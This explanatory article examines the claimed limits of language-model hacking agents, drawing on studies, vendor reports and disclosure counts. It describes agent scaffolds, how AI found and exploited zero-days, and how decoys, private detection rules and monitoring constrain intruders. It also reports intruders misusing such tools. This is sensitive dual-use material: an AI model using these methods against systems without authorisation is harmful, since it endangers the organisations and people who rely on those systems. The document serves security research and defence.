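# The limits of AI hacking tools: unknown vulnerabilities, unfamiliar defences and recognisable attack patterns

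## What are language-model attack tools, and which three limits are attributed to them?

Language-model attack tools are programs that use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to look for weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. Researchers and security companies built many of them to test defences, and criminals and state-backed intruders now use the same software. People who study these tools say the programs have three limits: they struggle to find weaknesses that nobody knows about, to get past defences that weren't in the model's training data, and to avoid overused techniques that defenders recognise.

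The legitimate use of such a tool is penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its own systems, within an agreed scope, so that it can fix weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Skilled testers are scarce. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) cites an industry estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers, and gives that shortage as a reason to automate the work.

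A program that finds a way into a hospital's network takes the same steps whether the hospital or an extortionist started it. The only difference between a test and an attack is permission, which is given in a contract, outside the software. Security specialists call such software dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes users of AI testing tools, including one named Cairn, who had left their control panels open to the internet. More than 20 of the Cairn panels pointed to malicious activity, but the investigation also found a considerable number of apparently legitimate tests.

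### From adviser to agent

The early tools only gave advice. With PentestGPT, a research prototype from 2023, a human tester described the target, the model suggested a next step, and the tester typed the command and pasted the result back. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that each later design removed a bottleneck in the one before. Developers first gave the model direct access to scanning programs and a command line, so the tester no longer had to relay commands and results. Long jobs then filled the model's working memory with old output until its reasoning degraded. From 2024 developers split the job among several cooperating models, so each had less to keep track of. Those systems still learned from human demonstrations, which limited them to techniques human testers already knew.

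The newest designs loosen that last constraint. Developers let a model attempt practice break-ins and reward it when a program verifies that it has succeeded, for instance by gaining administrator rights on the practice machine. He and colleagues report that models trained this way can discover attack strategies outside the human examples. The training is expensive because successful sequences are rare and each attempt needs a fresh copy of the target.

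Unlike chatbots, these systems are agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop. A bare model takes one prompt and returns one response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as observing the current state, selecting an action, carrying it out and reasoning over the result before selecting the next action.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up work. News reports often call it a harness. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the body, frame and wheels. A current example is ARTEX, an open-source scaffold from the summer of 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the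 objective into tasks, and worker agents perform the tasks with security tools and record their findings in a shared graph. ARTEX's developer meant it for authorised testing, but intruders were using it within weeks.

People still use the advisory style alongside agents. Happe's term "vibe-hacking" means interactive work in which a person stays in charge and hands the tedious parts to a model.

### The basic terms

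A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and for which no fix exists. A known vulnerability is one that is public. Attackers may still be able to use it, because many computers run old software for months after a fix appears.

An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. In the example, the exploit is the push in the right place with the right force. Someone can know about the latch and still be unable to open the window, so finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills.

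Controls are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack, such as a company's login checks, filters and monitoring. Monitoring works in two main ways. Signature detection checks for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as a file's fingerprint, that identify attacks seen before. It is like a guard checking visitors against photographs of convicted burglars. Behavioural detection depends on what an intruder does, in what order and how fast, as when a guard notices a visitor trying every door handle along a corridor.

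The photographs don't help identify a first-time burglar. Similarly, the survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) reports that detection based on known signatures often misses attacks that use zero-days. The guard in the corridor can catch a first-time burglar, but will sometimes stop a lost delivery driver. Such a false alarm is called a false positive.

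An unfamiliar control is a defence whose workings the model could not have learned in training, such as a private detection rule written by the system's owner. Another example is a decoy, a fake system or credential with no legitimate use, so any contact with it raises an alarm.

### The stages of an intrusion

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, list the standard phases of penetration testing as reconnaissance, enumeration, exploitation and post-exploitation. In these phases, an intruder surveys the target, gets in, widens the access and then pursues the attack's goal. Testers search broadly at first, then follow promising paths in depth, repeatedly deciding whether to give up on a path.

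During the survey, the intruder works out which machines are reachable and what software they run. Much of this is matching, such as comparing a program's version number with a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Behavioural detection can recognise tools that all survey in the same order and at the same inhuman pace, so the limit on recognisable techniques can apply before anyone has broken in.

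The limit on unknown vulnerabilities matters when an intruder is trying to get into a system. If the owner has fixed every known vulnerability and no password has leaked, the intruder may need a zero-day, a flaw that nobody has reported. Often, though, a known vulnerability remains unfixed or a password has leaked, so a tool that never finds a zero-day can still get in.

An intruder usually starts with one ordinary account on one machine, then tries to gain administrator rights there (privilege escalation) and to reach other machines (lateral movement). Private rules and decoys have much of their effect at this stage, because an outsider cannot read about them in advance. A model that has learned how networks usually look may mistake a planted password for one left by accident. Each further step also leaves records, which gives defenders more chances to spot a familiar technique.

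The goal might be to copy files or lock them for ransom, or, in a penetration test, to produce a written report. Controls on outgoing data or mass changes to files can still limit the damage if somebody acts in time. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI alert, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

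### The three limits as testable claims

Deng and colleagues state two of the limits directly. Their agent failed on a practice machine that used a custom game protocol with no public documentation, and they conclude that current designs cannot carry out genuinely novel exploitation. They also argue that an agent cannot tell a real vulnerable service from a convincing trap. The third limit, that the tools use recognisable techniques, has less direct support. Happe read the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by mid-2025 and found attackers using models to speed up their work, but no novel methods of attack. Happe adds that repeatedly running an unreliable tool might trigger detection in a test that has to stay covert.

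Stated so that evidence could count against them, the claims are these:

1. The tools cannot reliably find vulnerabilities that nobody knows about. Repeated discoveries in real, current software would refute this, if the tool had no hint about where the flaw lay and the maintainers confirmed that each flaw was genuine and new to them.
2. A tool that succeeds against a target tends to fail once the owner adds an unfamiliar control. The refuting observation is a comparison: the same tool attacks the same target with and without a control that its model could not have learned about, and succeeds about equally often.
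3. The tools fall back on overused techniques, and defenders detect them for that reason. To refute this, a tool would have to reach its goal repeatedly on a well-monitored network, without raising an alarm, against defenders who had studied its earlier attacks.

The third claim, that these tools attack in recognisable patterns, can still be true of a tool that sets off every alarm, but it matters less if the tool finishes before anyone responds.

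The claims date from when models were much weaker. Much of the evidence behind them comes from experiments in 2024, and even Deng and colleagues tested no models newer than those of late 2025. The first limit has since largely disappeared, while the other two now depend on the target and on how fast its defenders respond.

Success against the first limit, unknown vulnerabilities, is easily mistaken for evidence about the third, recognisable attack patterns. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) documents a version of this mistake among defenders. Many detection systems based on machine learning look for novel behaviour during an attack, and their designers present this as zero-day detection. But a zero-day attack is defined by the undisclosed vulnerability it exploits, and the attacker's behaviour before and after using it may be ordinary.

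There is a similar difference between a new vulnerability and a new type of vulnerability. Meyers told ABC News in December 2026 that there is "nothing new under the sun" in these attacks, because the AI systems have not come up with new types of vulnerability or new classes of exploit. That may well be right, but it doesn't affect the first claim, because a zero-day can be a very old kind of mistake in a place where nobody had looked.

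### Model, scaffold, budget and operator

An attack tool may fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's abilities. Deng and colleagues ran the original PentestGPT scaffold on 104 practice challenges in website security, and it completed 27% with GPT-4o and 42% with GPT-5. The scaffold was the same, so this difference does come from the model.

The researchers also held the model fixed and varied the software around it. GPT-5.2 with little more than a command line completed 54% of the same challenges. The figure rose to 85% when they added structured tool interfaces, a planner that estimates how hard each path is and a memory kept outside the conversation. Testing only the bare version would therefore have understated the model's ability on these challenges by 31 percentage points. Which additions help depends on the task. On a simulated company network of five machines, the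 bare version took over two. Adding only the tool interfaces did not change that number, but the planner and the memory raised it to four.

The fifth machine shows a limit of budget, which covers the time, money and text that a tool may use. The agent identified the chain of steps it needed but could not complete it within its token limit, the cap on how much text the model can process. Budget also limits how many times a tool can try. Happe recounts a search in 2025 in which the researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model the same portion of Linux code 100 times, and the model correctly identified a vulnerability in 8 of the runs. If each run independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.08$, that is about 81% for twenty runs but only 8% for one, so someone who paid for a single run would probably have concluded that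 the model could not find the flaw.

When the tool is reading a copy of the code on the attacker's own computer, repeated attempts cost only money. On a live network, each extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. A larger budget can therefore ease the first limit, the difficulty of finding unknown vulnerabilities, but worsen the third, recognisable attack patterns.

The operator is the person who picks the target, words the objective and decides when to stop. Tools such as ARTEX reduce the skill this takes, and the FBI warns that they let people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. Operators still make their own mistakes. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon's investigators could read an intruder's prompts and the operation's history because the server running Cairn was open to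 the public. The intruder's exposure came from a badly secured server, so it is not evidence that the model's techniques were easy to recognise.

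## Why were models expected to fail at anything they had not seen before?

All three limits rest on the same argument about training data. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. A language model learns from published text.
2. Published text does not contain zero-days, private controls or attack techniques that defenders cannot yet detect.
3. A model cannot do what its training text did not contain.
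4. A model will therefore fail to find zero-days, to get past private controls and to attack unnoticed.

Models learn from published text, but they depend on it less than they once did. Developers now also reward models for successful practice break-ins, so models learn from results that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company had trained specifically for tasks such as finding zero-days. While it works, an agent may also be able to read the target's source code, its error messages and the web, including information that was not in its training data.

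No published text describes a zero-day flaw, but the flawed code itself may well be public, and the model may have read it. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that a leading model has absorbed vast amounts of source code and every documented type of bug before anyone gives it a prompt.

The argument applies better to a private security control, such as an unpublished detection rule. The rule cannot be in any model's training data, although the manual for the product that runs it may be.

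The argument that models fail at anything they have not seen before doesn't apply to undetected techniques, because whether a technique is detected depends on how well the network is monitored. A method from a beginner's textbook will go unnoticed on a network that nobody monitors. If models keep repeating common techniques, it is probably because their training text contains those techniques, rather than because it lacks others.

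The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a model cannot do what its training text did not contain. A new flaw is not necessarily a new kind of flaw, and a model may be able to work out a fact that it cannot remember.

### New flaws and new kinds of flaw

Researchers call a type of software mistake a class, and a particular case of it in a particular program an instance. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, give the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. This class has been publicly known since at least 2011, but in 2021 attackers used a new instance of it against Microsoft in one of the biggest hacks on record.

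The training-data argument applies only to new classes of vulnerability. A model trained on thousands of reports of request forgery can look for the same kind of flaw in a company's billing software, even if none of the reports cover that software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that most of the security flaws people discover each year are variants of earlier ones and that new classes are uncommon. Human researchers therefore spend much of their time looking for known patterns in new places. CSET argues that language models' tendency to reflect their training data, often criticised as a lack of creativity, can be a strength in this kind of work.

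Current results fit this picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's model found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, has regularly received reports of genuine bugs found by AI tools. But he writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the tools find new instances of the usual errors, and that no AI has yet reported a wholly new kind of vulnerability to the project.

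So a weaker version of the limit may still hold. Ptacek describes a fellow researcher who expects agents to produce working zero-days in almost everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. The best human researchers know a lot that they have never written down, and it is unclear whether a model can reproduce it. Ptacek replies that most exploit development isn't new science, and that the most important findings in those 15 years tended to be the boring ones. If he is right, a model that finds only known kinds of flaw could still find most of the flaws that matter.

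### Remembering and working out

A model needs only recall to match a version number to a known vulnerability, but it has to reason when it sends a program unusual input and uses the error message to adjust its next guess. In that case the answer need not appear in any text, because each reply from the target gives the model new information.

OpenAI's 2026 report *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes tests of the model of that name in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defences. In one scenario, the planned route depended on a vulnerability from 2025, and the testers had originally meant to give the model web access. They ran the scenario without that access, and the model still found and used the flaw by probing the service and watching how it responded.

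In the other scenario, an internal server ran a modified version of a program. The model had to notice this, find a copy of the modified program, work out how it behaved and then break into the server. Earlier models managed this only when the testers told them the exact memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

Training still matters in such cases, because nobody can analyse an unfamiliar program without knowing a lot about programs in general. A model uses the methods it learned in training to get the missing facts from the target. This stops working when the target gives no useful reply or when a wrong guess can't be undone.

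### The experiments of 2024

The training-data argument seemed to have strong experimental support. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, mostly in web software, reproduced on isolated machines. The agent had a command line, a browser, web search and five tries at each vulnerability. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it was also given the public description of the vulnerability, and one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none even with the description.

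The gap between 13 successes in 15 and one in 15 is too large to be luck. The standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 98% for the first and from just above zero to about 32% for the second, so they do not overlap. The size of the drop is much less certain, because both intervals are wide and the 15 flaws were not a random sample. The researchers kept only open-source cases that they could reproduce.

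Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. Without the description, however, the agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. With the description, it failed on only two of the 15. The description must therefore have helped the agent exploit the flaws as well as find them.

One possible reason is web search. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, all simple and linked from the official catalogue entries. Only an agent with a description knows what to search for. If this is the reason, the 87% largely measures how well GPT-4 can fetch and adapt someone else's exploit. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a description, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.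 Fang and colleagues published neither their prompts nor its output, so outsiders could not tell how much of the agent's success came from retrieval rather than reasoning.

The simple scaffold, which was 91 lines long and had no planner, probably accounts for part of the 7%. Without a description, the agent typically picked one type of attack and kept trying versions of it instead of switching to another. It took about 21 actions per run, against 24 with the description, even though it also had to find the flaw. Fang and colleagues suspected that the model was running short of space in its context window, and predicted that a planner and subagents would help.

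The study is also poor evidence that GPT-4 failed on whatever it had not read about. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and with the description the agent exploited nine of those 11. Web search might explain that. But even without descriptions, the agent identified a larger share of the newer flaws than of the whole set, which is the opposite of what the training-data argument predicts. (The paper gives the share as 55.6%. No whole number out of 11 produces that figure, so the exact rate is doubtful.)

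Members of the same group, including Fang, soon tested the prediction about planning in a follow-up by Zhu and colleagues. A planning agent explored a website and decided what to try on which pages, and a manager agent then passed the work to six specialists. Four each handled one class of web flaw, one ran a scanning program and one was a generalist. The researchers gave each specialist five or six documents on its subject.

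The follow-up tested agents on 14 vulnerabilities that became public only after GPT-4's training cutoff. The agents received no descriptions of the vulnerabilities, and the researchers made sure the agents did not look them up on the web, so Rohlf's objection does not apply.

The team of agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities within five tries, and 18% of individual tries succeeded. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 4.3 times over earlier designs, compares individual tries by the team with those by a single GPT-4 agent that also had no descriptions of the vulnerabilities. Over five tries, which the researchers treat as their main measure, the team did 2.0 times better. Schneier (2024), in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, quotes the abstract of an earlier version with slightly different numbers, 15 vulnerabilities and an improvement of up to 4.5 times.

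Both arrangements used the same model, so the improvement came from the software around it. When the researchers called the specialists at random instead of through the planner, success over five tries fell to a sixth. Without the documents, success on individual tries fell by more than half, as one would expect if general knowledge about a class of flaw helps with a new instance.

Some of the remaining failures had an ordinary cause. In one ticketing application, the agents never found the flaw because it sat behind an address that appeared nowhere on the website. They needed a better way to explore the site, and reading more about that class of flaw would not have helped them much.

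Zhu and colleagues call the 14 vulnerabilities zero-days because the agent did not know about them, but the flaws were already public. Schneier points out that the agents were not finding new vulnerabilities, so the follow-up only shows that GPT-4 could sometimes exploit these flaws without a description. In one partial exception, an agent attacking a test application exploited a flaw that was not the one on the researchers' list, though it belonged to a familiar class.

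The gap was smaller still in a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which set agents running GPT-4o against 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. Agents exploited up to 25% with a description and up to 13% without one, again within five tries. One agent did better without descriptions because it was free to find an easier flaw in the same application. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the test and on whether the agent gets credit for exploiting a different flaw.

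These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a table of published results, lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 90% on a single try in February 2026, though the rules may have been different.

### What no method can do

Finding vulnerabilities also has a mathematical limit. CSET notes that checking whether any path through a program leads to an exploitable state is, in general, an undecidable problem, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

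The reasoning goes back to the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If someone had a perfect vulnerability finder, they could take any program $P$, seal it off so that it can do no harm itself, and write a second program $Q$ that runs $P$ and lets anyone take over the computer if $P$ ever stops. $Q$ would be exploitable exactly when $P$ stops, so checking $Q$ with the finder would reveal whether $P$ stops. Since this would work for every program, which Turing proved to be impossible, a perfect finder cannot exist.

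This holds for language models, scanning programs and human experts alike, so it is no reason to expect models to do worse than people. It also does not determine how many flaws a method can find in a particular program, such as a web browser. A tool could always miss some flaws and still find thousands. This matters mostly to defenders, who cannot assume that a program is safe just because a search found nothing. CSET similarly warns that a failed attempt to exploit a repaired program is useful evidence, but does not prove that the repair is complete.

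A more immediate problem is that the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its complexity, so no tool can check them all. CSET expects language models to help by narrowing the search to the parts of a program most likely to contain flaws.

### When search becomes a matter of budget

If finding and exploiting flaws is a search, an attacker's budget may matter more than the model's training data. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* gives two conditions for this. The agent must be able to explore possible solutions by itself, with a suitable environment and tools and enough basic ability that more computing leads to more progress. It must also have a fast and accurate way to check a solution without asking a person.

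Writing exploits meets both conditions well. An exploit makes a program do something it normally can't, so a test only has to check whether the program did it.

Heelan tried this on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had already found a zero-day in QuickJS, and no public exploit for it existed. Heelan then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for six scenarios with different goals and exploit mitigations (standard protections that make vulnerabilities harder to use).

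The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours, and the successful run cost about $50. Heelan could still get solutions to harder tasks by spending more, and ran out of budget before reaching the limit of what the models could do.

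If the strict version of the training-data argument were right, the agents should have failed here, because nobody had published an exploit for this flaw. They succeeded by combining gaps in the protections in new ways, but the gaps themselves were ones that human exploit writers already use. Heelan found no description online of GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario, but suspects that some professionals know it. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox, so the experiment does not settle how agents would do against those.

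Heelan adds that a budget may buy less when the agent cannot search offline, because on a live network a wrong action can get the intruder thrown out and end the search. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, gets the intruder thrown out with probability $q$, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is then

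$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

however large the budget. If $p$ and $q$ are both 8%, the chance is 50%. In an offline search $q$ is zero, and the chance of success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

Heelan thinks the QuickJS results are weaker evidence about work inside a live network, but doubts that models will remain unable to do it. Engineers who run large computer systems face a similar problem, because they too can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the main database. If companies start selling agents that fully automate this job, Heelan would expect the same models to handle many of an intruder's tasks.

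Private controls and monitoring make an attack harder in this way. An intruder usually has no copy of the owner's detection rules to practise against. It also has no reliable automatic way to check whether it has been detected, because silence may mean that nobody noticed or that somebody is quietly watching. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range. One of the three it failed required it to discover the network's detection rules, and setting off too many alarms would lock it out temporarily.

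## Can they find vulnerabilities that nobody knew about?

Language models now find vulnerabilities that the maintainers of current software did not know about, with no hint about where to look, and maintainers have released fixes for hundreds of them. It is harder to say how many of the reported flaws are both genuine and new, how serious they are, and whether the surge of 2026 came from better models or from more money spent on searching.

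### How a model looks for a flaw

Programs rely on assumptions, for example that a number will never be negative or that only a logged-in user can reach a certain page. Many vulnerabilities are assumptions that the code fails to enforce. To find a vulnerability, a model reads the code, picks out an assumption that an outsider might be able to break, tries to break it on an isolated copy of the program, and keeps the result if it can reproduce it.

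In April 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers described a simple version of this method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked an agent, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and finished with either "no bug" or a report that included steps to reproduce the flaw.

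Hundreds of agents given the same program and the same request would often find the same bug, so the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The researchers then assigned each agent a different file to concentrate on, starting with the highest-rated. Finally, another agent read each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which filtered out problems that would affect almost nobody.

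Fuzzing, an older way to find unknown flaws, feeds a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. It has found many flaws, but it often misses those that appear only under rare conditions. Suppose a flaw appears only when one 32-bit number in the input has one particular value. A random guess is right with probability $1/2^{32}$, so at 1,000 guesses a second the search takes about 50 days on average. If two such numbers have to be right together, the average rises to more than 500 million years. Modern fuzzers do much better because they keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and try variations on it, but they still need some sign that they are getting closer. A model that reads the code can start from the condition and work backwards to an input that meets it.

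Rule-based scanners read the code and compare it with a list of known bad patterns, such as copying text without checking its length. They are fast, but their rules don't cover what a particular program is supposed to do.

Models are well suited to finding logic errors, which Carlini and colleagues define as gaps between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. If a shop's website lets one customer open another customer's invoice, nothing crashes and every line of code may look correct, so fuzzers and scanners will probably miss the error. A model can infer from the names, the comments and the rest of the code that invoices are private, then detect that nothing enforces this. Mythos Preview found many logic errors, including some that let people log in without a password or let a stranger become an administrator.

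Criminals may have benefited from the same ability. In May 2026 Google announced, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped develop. The flaw let intruders get round two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. TechRadar explains that a model can infer a developer's intent and relate an exception in the code to the security rule. But according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google based its assessment partly on overly explanatory comments in the exploit and an invented severity rating, which are good signs that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw.

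Models have their clearest advantage over older tools in finding logic errors, but their mistakes are also hardest to catch there. When a program misuses its memory, a checking tool can detect the misuse almost perfectly, so the researchers could discard mistaken reports automatically. No such tool exists for logic errors, and a person may have to decide whether the developers intended the behaviour.

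### From one find to thousands

An AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, in work by Google's security research team Project Zero, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing for policymakers from the think tank IAPS. Through most of 2025, reports of such finds numbered in the single or double digits.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the software as well-tested open-source code, so earlier searches had missed these flaws. Two months later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser.

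These numbers are not strictly comparable. The early finds were few enough for people to examine one by one, but Anthropic had checked only a small part of the thousands by hand when it announced them. Even so, a loose definition could hardly explain the rise from a few dozen finds a year to thousands within weeks.

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on unknown flaws because a test on known ones might only measure its memory. They add that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

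The model could also search for flaws in programs whose source code is secret. It reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program, then looked for flaws in the reconstruction and checked them against the original. The researchers report finding vulnerabilities this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They gave no details because the vendors had not yet fixed the flaws.

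#### The OpenBSD flaw

The best-documented example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It concerns TCP, the protocol computers use to send data in numbered pieces and resend whatever gets lost. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported an option that lets the receiving computer report which ranges have arrived, so the sender resends only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps in the data and updates it with each report.

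OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start, which was usually harmless by itself. The model then found a second problem in the same code. If a single report closed the only gap on the list and also opened a new one, the program would try to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine would crash.

This required the start of the range to test as both lower than one number and higher than another, larger one. That was possible because TCP's numbers wrap round to zero when they get too big, like the mileage counter in an old car, and OpenBSD's way of comparing them gives wrong answers when two numbers are extremely far apart. Nothing checked the start of the range, so an outsider could supply a number far enough away to make both comparisons come out true and crash the machine.

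No single line of this code is obviously wrong. The missing check is harmless without the faulty list update, and nobody could reach that update without the odd behaviour of the comparison. A fuzzer would have needed luck to hit the right combination. The bug caused a crash rather than a takeover, but an attacker could have used it to take machines offline repeatedly.

Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so a few hundred dollars per finding is a fairer estimate of the price.

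#### What outsiders could check in April

At first, outsiders could check very little of what Anthropic said it had found. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when it announced the model, so it withheld the details. For some of them it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing even one letter of the document gives a different hash, so when Anthropic publishes a report, readers can check that it is the one the company held in April, although they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw it describes is real.

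Anthropic hired outside experts to review the model's reports. In 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed by then, they gave the flaw the same severity as the model had, and in 98% they were within one level. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand additional critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. That is far from certain, because Anthropic sent the most severe-looking findings for review first, and the rest may be different.

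### What Project Glasswing has confirmed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview. The project gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from its partners between April and July 2026, and another 5,500 from the company's own open-source scans between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high. The figures rely on a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

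Outsiders can't check this, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs, is little help. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to early November, for all software from all sources. If the survey is right, Glasswing's partners found more than that in four months, so many of their flaws must be missing from the catalogue. That is plausible, because a company that finds a flaw in its own online service can fix it without telling anyone. Techzine reports that one partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

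The smaller total covers open-source software that Anthropic has searched itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on its website. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied some of the early figures to a security mailing list when the page first appeared. VulnCheck recorded the others.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
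|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed candidates that proved real | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the reviewed candidates are only about 17% of the total, and that the 94.2% doesn't apply to the rest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports.

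A real vulnerability is not necessarily a new one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The best evidence of new discoveries is therefore the 629 fixes that maintainers released after receiving Anthropic's reports. Maintainers may already have known about a few of these flaws, but that is very unlikely to explain hundreds of fixes, so 629 is a reasonable minimum for the number of flaws that were both real and unknown.

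VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result a "staggering failure". According to Cornelißen, the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen thinks this may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

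In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. The definition doesn't support that reading, but the duplicates do show that Anthropic had been counting some bugs twice. Anthropic has since removed the duplicates from the number of reports. Flaws that outsiders already knew about are listed as "withdrawn", a heading with 419 entries that also covers retractions and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing them.

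VulnCheck counts 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. The count is a useful independent check that the finds exist, but a poor measure of how many there are, because Anthropic delays publication to give users time to install fixes. Anthropic describes disclosed vulnerabilities as a lagging indicator of what its models can do.

The model's severity ratings are more doubtful than its findings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. This seems to conflict with the close agreement between the model and Anthropic's outside experts in April. The reason may be that the experts, like the model, judge a flaw mostly from the code, while maintainers also know whether anyone uses the program in a way that exposes the flaw.

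Most of the flaws that Anthropic has made public so far are memory errors, as expected from a search that concentrated on them. Some are logic errors, including a complete login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat and a flaw that let anyone forge certificates for a widely used encryption library.

### Google's statistics on AI-discovered vulnerabilities

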